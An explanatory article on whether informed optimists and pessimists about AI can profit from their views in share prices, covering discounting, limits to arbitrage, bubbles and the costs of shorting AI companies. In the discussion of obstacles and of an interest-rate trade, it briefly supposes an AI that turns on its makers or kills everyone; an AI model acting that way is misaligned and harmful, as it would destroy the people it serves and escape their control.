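# Whether informed pessimists and optimists can express their views about AI in asset prices

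## What does it take to profit from a belief about AI?

Investors act on their expectations about AI mostly by trading shares of companies that build it, supply it with chips and data centres, or use it. Economists and forecasters often treat the prices of those shares as a summary of what informed people expect, but this works only for beliefs that somebody can trade on at a profit. Some people think the companies are overpriced, and others think they are underpriced. Some expect AI to speed up economic growth beyond anything on record, and some expect it to kill everyone. Whether any of them can profit from being right depends on how prices form, which instruments they can use, and what the world looks like if they are right.

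### What a share price stands for

A share is a claim on part of a company's future profits. Its buyer pays now for money that arrives later, and later money is worth less, because the buyer could have earned interest in the meantime and because the profits may never come. Investors therefore discount. They divide a payment expected in t years by (1 + r)^t, where r, the discount rate, is the yearly return they require for waiting and for bearing the risk. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout*, write the value of a company as

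V₀ = Σ FCFₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ + TV_T / (1 + r)ᵀ

where FCFₜ is free cash flow, the cash left in year t after the company has paid its costs and investments, and TV_T is a single estimate for everything after year T. They point out that the same revenue forecast can support very different values, depending on what the analyst assumes about electricity, depreciation, competition and customers who leave.

If a share pays the same amount D every year forever, its price is P = D/r, where r is the discount rate. A share that pays $5 a year is worth $100 at a discount rate of 5%. If the payment doubles, the share is worth $200, but if the discount rate doubles too, it is worth $100 again. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this formula in an appendix to their January 2023 essay *AGI and the EMH* to point out that AI might raise the discount rate proportionally more than it raises future profits, which would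 lower share prices.

Trading should pull the price towards this value. Suppose some analysts work out that a $100 share is worth $120. They buy, which pushes the price up, and they have no reason to stop until it reaches $120. If they think it is worth $80, they sell. In the classic statement of this idea, *Efficient Capital Markets*, the economist Eugene Fama (1970) called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information. The efficient market hypothesis is that markets are efficient in this sense. Prices can still turn out wrong under the hypothesis, as long as nobody could have used the available information to make a better guess. Fama found little evidence against the hypothesis for past prices and public announcements, and some evidence against it for private information. He also called it an extreme hypothesis that nobody should expect to be literally true.

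Markets can be surprisingly good at pricing in hidden information. The essay by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish describes how the economist Armen Alchian noticed that shares in lithium producers had risen 461% after the announcement of the 1954 hydrogen bomb tests, while shares in producers of radioactive metals had stayed flat. Lithium was the secret ingredient. Some readers of the essay offered the coronavirus as a counterexample, because American shares began to crash only on 20 February 2020, weeks after some amateurs had started stocking up on supplies. Others replied that the date matched the first clear spread in several countries outside China, so the example is disputed.

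There is also a logical limit to how informative prices can be. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models a market with one safe asset and one risky asset whose return is u = θ + ε. Traders can learn θ by paying a cost c, but nobody can learn ε. Those who do not pay infer what they can from the price. Because the supply of the risky asset also varies at random, they cannot tell whether a high price reflects good news among informed traders or a scarce asset. This allows the informed traders to earn back c. Traders keep paying for information until the informed and uninformed are equally well off.

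Without the random supply, the price would reveal θ to everyone, so nobody would have a reason to pay for it. But if nobody paid, the price would contain no information, and it would become worthwhile for someone to pay, so the market has no equilibrium. Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that prices can only partly reflect what informed traders know. In their model, prices are more informative when information is cheaper or more precise, and when traders are less averse to risk. They derived these results for one form of risk aversion and normally distributed returns, and conjectured that they hold more widely, but the argument about who would pay for information hardly depends on those assumptions.

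Fama (1991), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, accepted this. He called the strict hypothesis "surely false" and preferred a weaker one, in which prices reflect information up to the point where acting on more of it would cost more than it earns. This is a large concession for AI, because a serious view on what AI will do to the economy in twenty years is expensive to form and slow to pay off. One commenter on the 2023 essay doubted that trading firms had any probability in mind for transformative AI, meaning AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards, through explosive growth or existential risk. The commenter argued that a price contains no information about transformative AI if the few traders who have a probability in mind control too little money to move it. Another reader found it hard to believe that so few had thought about it, given the publicity.

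### How a trader takes a position

Someone who owns an asset and gains when its price rises is *long*. A trader who buys a share at $100 and sells it at $130 makes $30. If the company fails, the trader loses $100 and no more.

In short selling, a trader borrows a share, sells it for $100, and must later buy one to return. If the price has dropped to $70, the trade earns $30, minus the lending fee, a yearly rate for borrowing the share. If the price has risen to $250, the trade loses $150. The potential loss is unlimited because a share price can rise without limit.

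Buying an option limits an investor's possible loss to the price of the option. A put option is the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a fixed date, and a call option is the right to buy one on the same terms. Suppose a one-year put at $100 costs $8. If the share falls to $70, the put is worth $30 and its buyer is $22 ahead. If the share stays above $100 all year, the buyer loses the $8, even if the share crashes a week after the option expires.

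Leverage means investing with borrowed money. A trader with $100 who borrows another $100 can buy $200 of shares. Before interest, a 10% rise in the shares earns the trader $20, or 20% of their own money, and a 10% fall loses the same amount. If the shares halve in value, the trader has nothing left after repaying the loan.

A trader who borrows to buy shares can be forced to sell before the price recovers. Margin is the collateral that a trader must keep with the broker, and a margin call is the broker's demand for more. Suppose a trader buys $200 of shares with $100 borrowed from a broker, who requires the trader's own stake to stay at 30% of the position or above. If the shares drop to $125, the trader still owes $100, so the stake is $25, or 20%. The broker asks for $12.50 to bring it back to 30%. If the trader cannot pay, the broker sells the shares at $125, and the trader misses any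 later gain, even if the shares are worth $400 a year later. Short sellers face margin calls when the price goes up.

### Four beliefs that are easy to confuse

A *valuation pessimist* thinks AI companies are worth less than their market price. The asset manager GMO (2026) took this position in January 2026. It expected the AI bubble to deflate, profits to plunge and valuations to fall severely. It compared the moment to 1929 and 2000, when investors also paid record multiples of record earnings.

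A *valuation optimist* thinks the companies are worth more than their price. In Axios' *Everything is coming up roses for the AI trade* (2025), several strategists called the chipmaker Nvidia undervalued at 23 times its yearly earnings, given expected sales growth of 50%. By comparison, the networking company Cisco traded at 140 times earnings before the dot-com crash.

A *transformation optimist* expects AI to raise economic growth far above anything seen before, whatever happens to particular companies. Chow and colleagues use a threshold of 30% growth a year, compared with about 2% in a normal rich economy. A *catastrophe pessimist* expects AI to cause extinction or a comparable disaster.

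The first two beliefs are about prices and the last two are about the world, which is why they combine so freely. Joe Davis, chief economist of the fund company Vanguard, wrote in Fortune (2024) that he would consider American shares overvalued even if he knew for certain that AI would succeed. He put them about 45% above the top of their fair range. A year later Vanguard (2025) gave its annual outlook the subtitle "Economic upside, stock market downside". Davis had not changed his mind by December 2026: in 财联社's *AI交易或迎分水岭* (2026), a report from the Chinese newswire also known as Cailian Press, he warns that investment may stall between the building of AI and its widespread use, and that AI builders could take the worst of it even if the technology does transform the economy. (Vanguard's hopes for the economy are modest by the standards of this debate. It thinks American growth could reach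 3%, and a transformation optimist has something ten times larger in mind.)

The internet is the usual precedent. Wang and Chen note that it became central to the economy, but that many internet companies of the late 1990s were worth far less than investors had paid. An investor can also be pessimistic about one company and optimistic about another. Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it*, makes this point about the internet in 1996, when some parts were wildly overvalued and others undervalued. The same article cites a November 2026 Bank of America survey in which a record net 38% of fund managers said companies were overinvesting in AI. This is a criticism of companies' spending, and only indirectly of their share prices.

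Transformation optimists do not necessarily have reason to buy AI shares. Chow and colleagues list four obstacles. Shares are worth nothing if the AI turns on its makers. Even if it doesn't, governments may seize the profits, or companies may have promised to cap them, as OpenAI had when the essay appeared. The first company to build transformative AI may not be publicly traded. Finally, the discount rate may rise, which would reduce the present value of future profits. Investors can also buy AI shares without expecting transformation. A buyer of Nvidia at 23 times earnings may expect only several good years of chip sales.

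A person can also hold both beliefs about the world at once. In the baseline of Chow and colleagues' model, transformative AI, once it arrives, has an 85% chance of bringing 30% growth and a 15% chance of ending humanity. Accepting those numbers makes someone a transformation optimist with a serious fear of catastrophe, but doesn't commit them to a view on whether Nvidia is cheap.

### Five conditions for a profitable trade

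A belief about AI, even a correct one, earns its holder money only if all of the following hold.

1. **The belief differs from what the price implies.** Disagreeing with the newspapers is not enough. If a share price already assumes 50% sales growth, a trader who expects 50% has no edge.
2. **An asset exists that pays if the belief is true.** The trader must also be able to buy it, or to sell it short.
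3. **Holding it is affordable.** Fees, interest, option prices and the returns given up elsewhere must not eat the expected gain in the time the belief takes to come true.
4. **The trader stays solvent until the price moves.** A position that pays in the end is worthless to someone whose broker closed it on the way.
5. **Money still has value in the world where the belief comes true.** Otherwise the trader has to collect and spend the gains before that world arrives.

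The first condition is hard to check because nobody can observe what a price implies. Judging a price wrong requires a model of the right price, and a mismatch may mean that the model is wrong instead. Fama's 1991 review calls this the joint-hypothesis problem. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a paper that AI agents wrote to the specification of an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, models people who buy AI shares as insurance against an AI that takes away their income. With a 1% chance of such an event per period, AI shares in the model cost roughly twice as much relative to their dividends as other shares. A valuation pessimist who attributed that price to euphoria would be wrong. The buyers in the model turn to listed shares because founders and early investors hold much of the unlisted AI equity and the public cannot buy it, so the second condition fails there.

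Chow and colleagues' own trade, a bet that interest rates will rise as transformative AI approaches, might not meet the fourth and fifth conditions. They admitted that the market might first move the wrong way and force the trader out, and that it might never correct if a hostile AI killed everyone overnight.

Simple arithmetic shows how the conditions on price, cost and the value of money interact. Take a claim that pays $1 if some event happens. It costs q today, plus k in holding costs, and the trader gives the event a probability p. Let v be what a dollar is worth to the trader in the world where the event has happened, compared with a dollar now. Ignoring interest and any reward for risk, the claim is worth buying only if

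p × v > q + k

Suppose a trader thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening, and a claim that pays $1 if it happens costs 20 cents to buy and another 5 cents to hold. If a dollar is worth as much after the event as it is today (v = 1), the trader pays 25 cents for a claim worth 50. If the event would make everyone so rich that an extra dollar does a tenth of the good it does today, v is 0.1 and the claim is worth only 5 cents. The trader should not buy it, even though they think the event is two and a half times as likely as the price suggests. If the event is extinction, v is zero, and the claim is not worth buying however likely the trader thinks the event is.

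## Why can a price stay wrong when informed traders know it is wrong?

A price can stay wrong because informed traders often can't wait for it to correct. A trader who is right about a share may run out of money or clients before its price moves. In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman argued that wrong prices should correct themselves. He reasoned that traders can push a price away from its proper value only if they tend to buy high and sell low, so they lose money to better-informed traders and eventually leave the market. This argument works if the better-informed traders can wait.

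Economists call trading against a wrong price *arbitrage*, and they call the costs and risks that stop informed traders from correcting the price *limits to arbitrage*. The lending fee is the most obvious limit for short sellers, but informed traders would face most of the risks even if borrowing shares were free.

### Betting against other people's mistakes

A *noise trader* trades on sentiment or error rather than information about value. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, showed that noise traders can keep a price wrong even when the asset itself carries no risk.

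Their model has two assets that pay the same dividend, r, in every period. Anyone can exchange one unit of the safe asset for one unit of consumption at any time, so its price is always 1. The other asset exists in a fixed quantity, and its price depends on what traders will pay. Since it pays the same dividends, it is also worth 1, and the informed traders know this. But every trader lives for only two periods and has to sell when old what they bought when young.

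A fraction μ of the traders are noise traders. They misjudge next period's price by an amount ρₜ, which is positive when they are too optimistic. It varies at random around an average of ρ*, with variance σ². If γ measures how much traders dislike risk, the price of the asset in fixed supply is

pₜ = 1 + μ(ρₜ − ρ*)/(1 + r) + μρ*/r − 2γμ²σ²/[r(1 + r)²]

The 1 is what the asset is worth. The term μ(ρₜ − ρ*)/(1 + r) is the effect of today's mood, and it is zero when noise traders are as optimistic as usual. The term μρ*/r is the effect of their usual optimism, which raises the price more because future generations of noise traders will share it. The last term is a discount that traders require because they have to sell to the next generation, whose mood they cannot predict.

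Suppose r is 5%, half of all traders are noise traders, ρ* is 0.02, σ is 0.2 and γ is 0.5. When noise traders are one standard deviation more optimistic than usual, their mood adds 0.095 to the price, their usual optimism adds 0.200, and the risk discount subtracts 0.181. The asset costs 1.114, about 11% too much. An informed trader who sells it short can expect to earn about 0.10 per unit by the next period, when the mood will probably have returned to normal. But the standard deviation of next period's price is also about 0.10, so the trade has roughly one chance in seven of losing money, and the trader will short only a limited amount. De Long and colleagues call the risk that a wrong price will get worse before it recovers *noise-trader risk*.

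Noise-trader risk on its own makes assets too cheap, because the risk discount always lowers the price. The theory can explain overpriced AI shares only if noise traders are also optimistic about AI. De Long and colleagues also found a gap in Friedman's argument. Their noise traders can earn higher average returns than informed traders by holding more of the asset that they themselves have made risky, but only if the asset is too cheap on average. If it is too expensive on average, noise traders earn less, as Friedman expected.

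The result depends on traders having short horizons. If the risky asset is too cheap, a trader who lives forever can buy it, sell the safe asset short, use the dividends from the risky asset to pay those owed on the safe one, and keep the difference in price. This trader never has to sell. Traders with long but finite lives also bet more aggressively than traders who must sell next period, because they collect dividends while they wait and have several chances to sell at a good price.

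Whether a trader's horizon is long depends on how long noise traders' mistakes last. In the example, their mood in one period has no effect on their mood in the next. If nine-tenths of their excess optimism carried over into the next period, the same change in mood would move the price seven times as far, and an informed trader could expect only a tenth of the mispricing to disappear by then.

De Long and colleagues applied the model to closed-end funds. These hold ordinary shares, but their investors can get money out only by selling their stake to someone else. Such a fund's worth is easy to work out, yet many trade well below the value of their holdings. The discount shrinks when a fund announces that it will let investors withdraw, as one would expect if the uncertain wait had caused it. Management costs and taxes are rival explanations, but De Long and colleagues argue that these cannot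 explain why the funds sometimes trade above the value of their holdings.

### Clients who leave after a loss

De Long and colleagues assumed that informed traders have short horizons. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, gave a reason. People who understand a market well usually invest other people's money, and their clients cannot judge the trades and can only look at the results.

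"The Limits of Arbitrage" begins with two nearly identical futures contracts on German government bonds, one priced at 240,000 marks in London and the other at 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt must deposit 6,500 marks, and makes 5,000 when the prices meet. If the Frankfurt price first climbs to 250,000 while the London price stays the same, the trader has to hand over another 5,000 marks at once. A trader who entered now would make 10,000 marks when the prices met, but a client whose money is already in the trade may see only the loss, conclude that the trader is incompetent, and take the money back.

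Their model has three dates, and a worked example is easier to follow in dollars. Take a company with ten million shares, each worth $100, which everybody will know at date 3. Until then noise traders undervalue it, and at date 1 they would pay only $70 if left to themselves. A group of specialist funds knows the true value and has $200 million to invest. Every $10 million that the funds spend raises the price by $1, so they push it up to $90. At date 2 the noise traders may come to their senses, and the price goes to $100. Or they may become gloomier, so that without the funds the price would be $60. In that case the funds' money at date 2 is

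F₂ = F₁ − a × D₁ × (1 − p₂/p₁)

where F₁ is the money they had at date 1, D₁ is the part of it they invested, and p₁ and p₂ are the prices. The expression in brackets is the percentage loss on the shares. The number a measures how clients react. If a is 1, the funds lose only what they lost on the shares. If a is 2, clients withdraw a further dollar for every dollar lost.

With a = 2 and all $200 million invested, the price falls to $72. The funds own 2.22 million shares and have lost $18 on each, or $40 million. Clients withdraw another $40 million, so the funds have to sell a quarter of their shares at $72, just before the price goes to $100. The funds are right about the company at every date, but they sell when a buyer can expect to make 39%, compared with 11% at date 1.

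The damage depends heavily on the clients:

| Client reaction (a) | Price at date 2 | Funds' money at date 2 | Part of holding sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $77.14 | $171 million | none |
| 1.2 | $76.36 | $164 million | 4% |
| 2 | $72.00 | $120 million | 25% |
| 3 | $60.00 | nothing | all |

Shleifer and Vishny used a = 1.2 in their example, which leads to fairly small forced sales. The funds still make the price swing more widely. At a = 2, each extra dollar that noise traders take off their valuation of the company lowers its price by $1.80, because the funds lose money and clients as the price falls.

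Funds that expect this will invest less from the start. In Shleifer and Vishny's example, they hold back some cash if the chance that other investors will be more pessimistic at date 2 is above 35%. If the chance is 50%, they invest only $174 million at date 1, and the price is $87 instead of $90. The price is therefore further from the company's true value of $100 before any fund has lost money. The model deals with an undervalued company, but a fund that has shorted an overvalued company is in the same position when the price rises.

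Clients who behave like this may be acting sensibly, because they cannot tell whether a loss came from bad luck, worsening sentiment or a bad manager. Shleifer and Vishny give the example of American bank shares in 1990 and 1991. Many funds that look for cheap shares bought them as they fell, lost most of their clients' money as the fall continued, and had to sell. Bank shares did very well afterwards, but many of these funds had closed by then.

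The financial crisis provides larger-scale evidence. In the university lecture notes *Limits of Arbitrage*, Franzoni (2026) reports research with Ben-David and Moussawi on hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds that can borrow and sell short. The funds cut their shareholdings by 12% and 31% in the worst quarters of 2007 and 2008. Client withdrawals and pressure from borrowing together explain 78% of these sales. The funds reduced long and short positions at the same time, which suggests they were shrinking rather than changing their minds about which shares were cheap.

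### How waiting eats up the return

A trader who never faces a withdrawal still has to consider how long the correction will take. If a share costs P and is worth V, and the gap closes after T years, the yearly gain from the correction is

(V/P)^(1/T) − 1

This comes on top of what an ordinary share would have earned. A share that costs $100 and is worth $150 is underpriced by 50% of its price.

| Years until the gap closes | Yearly gain | Yearly gain if holding the position costs 3% a year | Mispricing needed to gain 10% a year, before costs |
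|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 47% | 10% |
| 5 | 8.4% | 5.4% | 61% |
| 15 | 2.7% | −0.3% | 318% |

Costs of 3% a year use up the whole gain in a little under fourteen years. A trader who wants to earn 10% a year from a correction that takes fifteen years needs to buy the share for less than a quarter of what it is worth.

Shleifer and Vishny made the general point in 1990, in *Equilibrium Short Horizons of Investors and Firms*. Money tied up in a mispricing that corrects slowly can't be used to trade on ones that correct sooner. Traders therefore demand a bigger mispricing before they will trade assets whose value takes a long time to become clear, and the prices of those assets stay further from their value. Someone with views about what AI companies will earn in the 2040s could be right that the companies are mispriced by 50% and still be unable to interest any professional investor in the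 trade.

Traders also can't be sure how long a correction will take. Franzoni describes a study by Mitchell, Pulvino and Stafford of 82 cases between 1985 and 2000 in which a company's shares were worth less than its stake in another listed company, which implied that the rest of its business had a negative value. Prices took 236 days on average to return to normal, but the time ranged from one day to 2,796 days, or more than seven and a half years. In about 30% of cases they never did, for instance because the company went bankrupt or was bought. These pricing errors were unusually easy to identify, and valuing an AI company is far harder.

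Less certain bets can look bad for a long time even if they are good ones. Shleifer and Vishny (1997) discuss buying shares that are cheap compared with the company's assets. This strategy has beaten the market on average, but its odds of doing so in any single year were only about 60%. The odds were much better over five years, but a manager whose clients look at yearly results would have had to explain a disappointing year about four times in ten.

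Traders who must sell soon may not act on information about a distant event, even when they know the price is wrong. In principle, someone who knows that a share will be worth more in fifteen years could buy it now and sell it next year to another informed trader, who sells it to a third, and so on. But in the model in *Arbitrage Chains* (Dow and Gorton, 1994), a trader who must sell soon gains from good news about a share only if another informed trader has pushed up the price by then, and that next trader faces the same problem. If the event that would prove them right is far off, the chain is so likely to break that nobody starts it, and informed traders wait until the event is close. *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) summarises the result as traders using only information that they expect to affect prices in the short run.

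### Why an informed trader might buy

The traders described so far bet in the right direction, but too little. However, the economist John Maynard Keynes warned in 1936 that those who invest on long-term value run greater risks than those who try to "guess better than the crowd how the crowd will behave". An informed trader who accepts this may buy a share they know is overpriced because they expect it to become more so.

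Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, model how a price can stay too high after informed traders notice. The price rises for good reasons at first, then becomes too high at a moment nobody can observe. Informed traders notice one after another, and a trader who has just noticed does not know whether most others already have. No single trader has enough money to bring the price down. The boom ends only when a certain fraction of the informed traders have sold, or when it collapses for some other reason.

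Every trader would like to sell just before the crash, because only the early sellers get the high price. According to Brunnermeier's lecture slides, if all traders noticed at the same time that the price was too high, each would try to get out first and the boom would end at once. When they notice at different times, each has a reason to wait, and the boom can go on for a long time. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Levin, 2006), a set of notes on Abreu and Brunnermeier's paper, contrasts this with the earlier theories of De Long and colleagues and of Shleifer and Vishny. Abreu and Brunnermeier's traders could end the boom if they acted together, but they choose not to.

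Suppose a share worth $100 sells for $150 and rises by 2% a month during the boom. A trader who stays in for another month gains $3 if the boom continues and loses $50 if it ends. Staying in is profitable on average as long as the chance of a crash in that month is below about 6%. As time passes, the trader can be more confident that others have also noticed the share is overpriced, so the trader's estimate of the chance of a crash rises and eventually passes 6%.

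Public news matters in this model even if it contains little information, because traders all see it at the same time and can use it as a signal to sell. A sharp fall in AI shares after a minor announcement would therefore not prove that the announcement had much to do with their value.

The original model assumes that the price keeps climbing until enough informed traders sell. In 2012, Antonio Doblas-Madrid replaced this with a version in which all traders are rational and supply equals demand. *Finite Bubbles, Infinite Bubbles, and Crypto Assets* (Araujo and Doblas-Madrid, 2026) extends that version by specifying what happens after the crash. The basic idea holds in both later versions, but testing whether real investors behave this way requires data.

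### What hedge funds did in the dot-com boom

Brunnermeier and Nagel studied what 53 hedge fund managers owned between 1998 and 2000, using the quarterly shareholding reports that American law requires from institutions managing more than $100 million. They took the managers' names from lists published before the period began, so that later successes would not distort the sample. They defined technology shares as the 20% of Nasdaq companies with the highest prices relative to their sales. These shares roughly quadrupled in value in the two years to March 2000 and had lost more than half of that gain by the end of the year.

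At the peak of the boom in March 2000, technology shares made up 31% of hedge funds' shareholdings, compared with 21% of the whole market, which suggests that the funds were not betting against the boom. In the third quarter of 1999, they had raised the proportion from 16% to 29%, while it rose from 14% to 17% in the market. Technology shares then almost doubled in price by February 2000.

The reports do not cover short positions, so the funds might have held unreported bets against technology shares. To check this, Brunnermeier and Nagel compared the funds' monthly returns with those of the market and of technology shares. The largest funds' returns rose and fell with technology shares in a way that ruled out large hidden bets against them. Even funds that specialise in short selling did not single out technology shares until after July 1999, and these funds managed only about 0.3% of all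 hedge fund money.

Brunnermeier and Nagel doubt that hedge funds believed the prices were right, because the funds timed their sales well. On average, they owned 0.54% of a technology company one quarter before its share price peaked, and 0.40% by the end of the quarter in which it peaked. The technology shares they held beat similar shares by about 4.5% in the following quarter, while their other shares showed no such advantage. This suggests that the funds knew the boom would end. But the data cover only twelve quarters, and the 4.5% is barely distinguishable from luck. The funds also held only 0.3% of American shares, so the study shows what informed investors did but not how much they contributed to the boom.

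Soros Fund Management's history shows the risks informed traders faced during the internet bubble. The firm later said it had called the bubble's end too early in 1999. It changed course and raised technology shares from under 20% to about 60% of its shareholdings in the third quarter. Its main fund profited from the last months of the boom and attracted new money, but clients withdrew when the shares fell.

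Julian Robertson's Tiger Management sold almost all its technology shares in 1999, and its returns suggest that it had a modest short position in them. Clients began to leave. In October 1999 Tiger raised the notice they had to give for withdrawals from three months to six, but they still took out about a quarter of the money in one of its funds in the last three months of the year. In March 2000, just as technology shares began to fall, Robertson announced that he was closing the firm.

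Tiger's fate closely fits Shleifer and Vishny's model, but it is one case. Brunnermeier and Nagel had complete monthly figures on deposits and withdrawals for only two funds. Omega Advisors, another of the five largest managers in their sample, also held few technology shares and outlived the boom by many years. Betting against the boom was dangerous for a fund with nervous clients, but a fund could survive if it only avoided technology shares.

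Sophisticated funds that own shares in an AI company do not necessarily think the price is fair. Some of the best-informed investors of 1999 owned shares that they probably considered far too expensive.

### Can diversified or patient investors solve the problem?

One objection is that informed investors do not need to risk much on any single mispricing. If a million of them each bet a little against a thousand unrelated mispricings, their gains and losses will mostly cancel out, and prices will be right even though no investor takes a serious risk. De Long and colleagues accept this for mispricings of individual companies, so their theory requires noise traders to be wrong about many shares at the same time.

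A formula in Franzoni's notes, based on a model by Gromb and Vayanos, shows how much depends on finding a good hedge. When noise traders demand an extra amount u of an asset, its price moves away from its expected payoff by

α × σ² × (1 − c²) × u

Here α is the risk aversion of informed traders, σ² is the variance of the asset's payoff, and c is its correlation with another, correctly priced asset they can use as a hedge. With a perfect hedge (c = 1), the pricing error disappears. With a correlation of 0.9, it is 19% as large as without a hedge, and with a correlation of 0.5, it is 75% as large.

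A trader who thinks that one chipmaker is overpriced compared with another can sell the first and buy the second, which hedges against news about AI in general. Someone who thinks that the whole AI sector is overpriced has no similar hedge. Brunnermeier and Nagel make the same point about technology shares in 1999. Wang and Chen note that the profits of AI companies may all depend on the investment cycle, energy prices and a few giant firms, so bets against several of them would tend to fail together. Traders should therefore keep the prices of AI companies roughly in line with each other, but they do much less to correct the price level of the whole sector.

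Shleifer and Vishny add that a few specialists, rather than a million small investors, do most of the trading against pricing errors, because understanding a market takes years. These specialists put a large part of their money into a few positions. Shleifer and Vishny admit that well-known errors shrink as more people trade against them, though slowly.

The other objection is that some investors can wait. Shleifer and Vishny agree that enough of them could undo the effect of forced sales, since once the price stops falling, other funds stop making the losses that frighten their clients. They doubt there would be enough after a large shock, because by then most people who understand the market have already invested what they have, and outsiders lack the knowledge to step in.

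Funds could also refuse to let clients withdraw. In 1993, however, closed-end funds, which do this, owned only $20 billion of American shares, while open-end mutual funds, which let clients withdraw when they like, owned $617 billion. Stein argues in *Why Are Most Funds Open-End?* that because clients prefer funds they can leave, funds compete for money by allowing withdrawals, and the market ends up with too few funds that can hold a trade that is slow to pay off.

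People who invest their own money without borrowing cannot be forced to sell, and their existence is a good reason to doubt that a large and obvious undervaluation would last for decades. But they too earn only 2.7% a year from a 50% mispricing that takes fifteen years to close. And if the shares are overpriced, a patient investor who owns none of them can push the price down only by selling short.

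A trader with little money can also try to make the price correct sooner. Ljungqvist and Qian (2014), in *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?*, studied small short sellers who spent considerable resources on identifying overvalued companies and then published their evidence. Shareholders who believed them sold, so the price fell without the short sellers having to push it down themselves. This works when the short seller knows something that the owners do not. A pessimist about AI valuations usually has only an argument about public facts, such as the record multiples of record earnings that worry GMO.

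## What does it cost to bet against an AI company?

Most AI shares are cheap to borrow. In October 2026 a short seller paid about 0.47% a year to borrow shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, according to *Biggest short-interest movers, October 20, 2026*, a list from the data firm ORTEX (Hillerberg, 2026). The bigger expense is the money a short seller must set aside in case the price rises before it falls. Other ways of betting on a fall avoid that problem but have their own costs.

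### How a short sale works

The broker first has to find shares to borrow. Most come from index funds, pension funds and other long-term owners, which earn part of the lending fee. American rules forbid a short sale unless the broker has good reason to think it can get the shares.

The trader then sells the borrowed shares, and the proceeds go to the lender as collateral, usually topped up to 102% of the shares' value. The amount changes daily with the share price. The lender pays interest on this cash, minus the lending fee. If interest rates are 4% and the fee is 0.5%, the lender pays 3.5%. Large funds receive most of that interest, while small customers often get little or none. If the company pays a dividend during the loan, the trader must pay the lender the same amount.

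The loan of shares normally has no fixed end. The lender can raise the fee from one day to the next, or recall the shares, for example because it wants to sell them. If the shares are recalled, the short seller must find another lender or buy them back at that day's price. Someone who plans to wait five years for an AI company's shares to fall therefore risks having to close the bet early.

A short position also grows as it loses money. If a share triples after a trader has shorted $100 of it, the trader owes $300 of shares, and the next 10% rise costs $30 instead of $10. An ordinary investment in a share shrinks as the price falls, so each further 10% fall loses less money.

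### How much money a short seller needs

American brokers require a short seller to put up at least half the value of the shares at the start. A trader who shorts one share at $100 therefore has $150 in the account, made up of the $100 from the sale and $50 of their own money. If the price becomes P, the trader's stake is 150 − P. Brokers must also require the stake to stay at 30% of the shares' current value or above:

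150 − P ≥ 0.3 × P

The condition fails when P goes above 150/1.3, or $115.38. A rise of about 15% is enough to trigger a margin call.

Traders can protect themselves by setting aside more money. With $100 of their own for each $100 of shares, they can keep the bet open through a price rise of 54%. To keep it open through a doubling, they need $160. But if the share ends three years 30% below its starting price, the profit is $30 on $160, or about 6% a year before interest and fees. Setting aside enough to keep the bet open until the price falls therefore takes away most of the return.

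AI shares often move by more than 15%. Nvidia's rose by 31.48% on 23 November 2026, when its board announced the return of Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive earlier that month. The share closed at $165.05, according to 财联社's *大空头”伯里完美闪避英伟达暴涨，上周五削减四分之三看跌仓位* (2026), which implies a price of about $125.50 on the previous trading day. A trader who had shorted it at that price with the minimum deposit lost 63% of that deposit and faced a margin call of $26 a share.

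People who were already short had done very well over the same three weeks. Hillerberg (2026), in *Nvidia short sellers beat GameStop*, estimates that they made $14.7 billion in the ten trading days to 10 November, as the price dropped from $217.94 to $168.89. ORTEX knows of no more profitable two weeks for short sellers of any American share in at least ten years. If Nvidia's short sellers were still short the 280 million shares that ORTEX counted on 10 November, they lost about $11 billion when the price jumped on 23 November.

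A short seller can also be right that a share is overpriced and still lose money. Suppose a share trades at $130 but is worth $100, and its value grows 8% a year. If the price takes five years to match that value, both will be $147, and the short seller will have lost $17 before interest. The usual solution is to also buy $130 of a broad share index. If the index returns 8% a year too, it gains $61, and the two positions together make $44. Hedgeweek's *Short sellers build record bearish positions in US equities* (2026) describes many short sellers doing something like this, after almost four years of rising American share prices had made unhedged bets too painful.

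### When borrowing is expensive

*The Market for Borrowing Stock* (D'Avolio 2002) uses a large lender's records from April 2000 to September 2001. Borrowing cost under 1% a year for 91% of the shares. The other 9% cost 4.3% a year on average, and for a handful each month the fee was higher than the interest rate. Lenders recalled about 2% of the shares on loan in an average month, and short sellers whose shares were recalled waited 23 trading days on average before the lender could supply them again. Expensive loans and recalls were more common where investors disagreed more about a company, so anyone who wants to short AI companies may face both.

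The fee for borrowing a share also varies over time. Engelberg, Reed and Ringgenberg (2018), in *Short-Selling Risk*, measured how uncertain each share's future fee was. Shares with more uncertain fees had less short selling, less accurate prices and lower later returns, as one would expect if the risk of a higher fee keeps pessimists away. The effect on prices was larger for trades that took longer to pay off.

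Shares that are hard to borrow are often the ones most worth shorting. Muravyev, Pearson and Pollet (2025), in *Anomalies and Their Short-Sale Costs*, examined 162 trading strategies from the academic literature. Each buys one group of shares and shorts another, for instance because the second group looks expensive compared with its earnings. The strategies earned about 0.15% a month on average before lending fees and roughly nothing after them. Excluding shares that were expensive to borrow removed most of the profit even before fees. These strategies trade hundreds of shares mechanically, so the result does not rule out profits for someone who has studied one AI company closely. But it suggests that shorting an obviously overpriced share is not profitable when the share costs 20% a year to borrow.

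### Which AI companies short sellers bet against

Short sellers have borrowed and sold very little of the largest AI companies' stock. On 10 November 2026 they were short about 1.2% of Nvidia's float (the shares that the public can trade). The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz found a median of 1.1% for the biggest cloud companies in mid-2026. By comparison, the median for American companies worth more than $2 billion was 5.5% in mid-November, according to *Most shorted stocks, week of November 9, 2026* (Hillerberg, 2026).

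Companies that specialise in AI data centres are at the other extreme, with a median of 16.8% according to Tunguz. Some small AI software companies are higher still, including SoundHound AI at 36.3% and C3.ai at 32.2%. The ORTEX lists also give lending fees and "days to cover", which Fidelity defines as short interest divided by the average number of shares traded in a day. This roughly measures how long short sellers would need to buy back the shares they owe.

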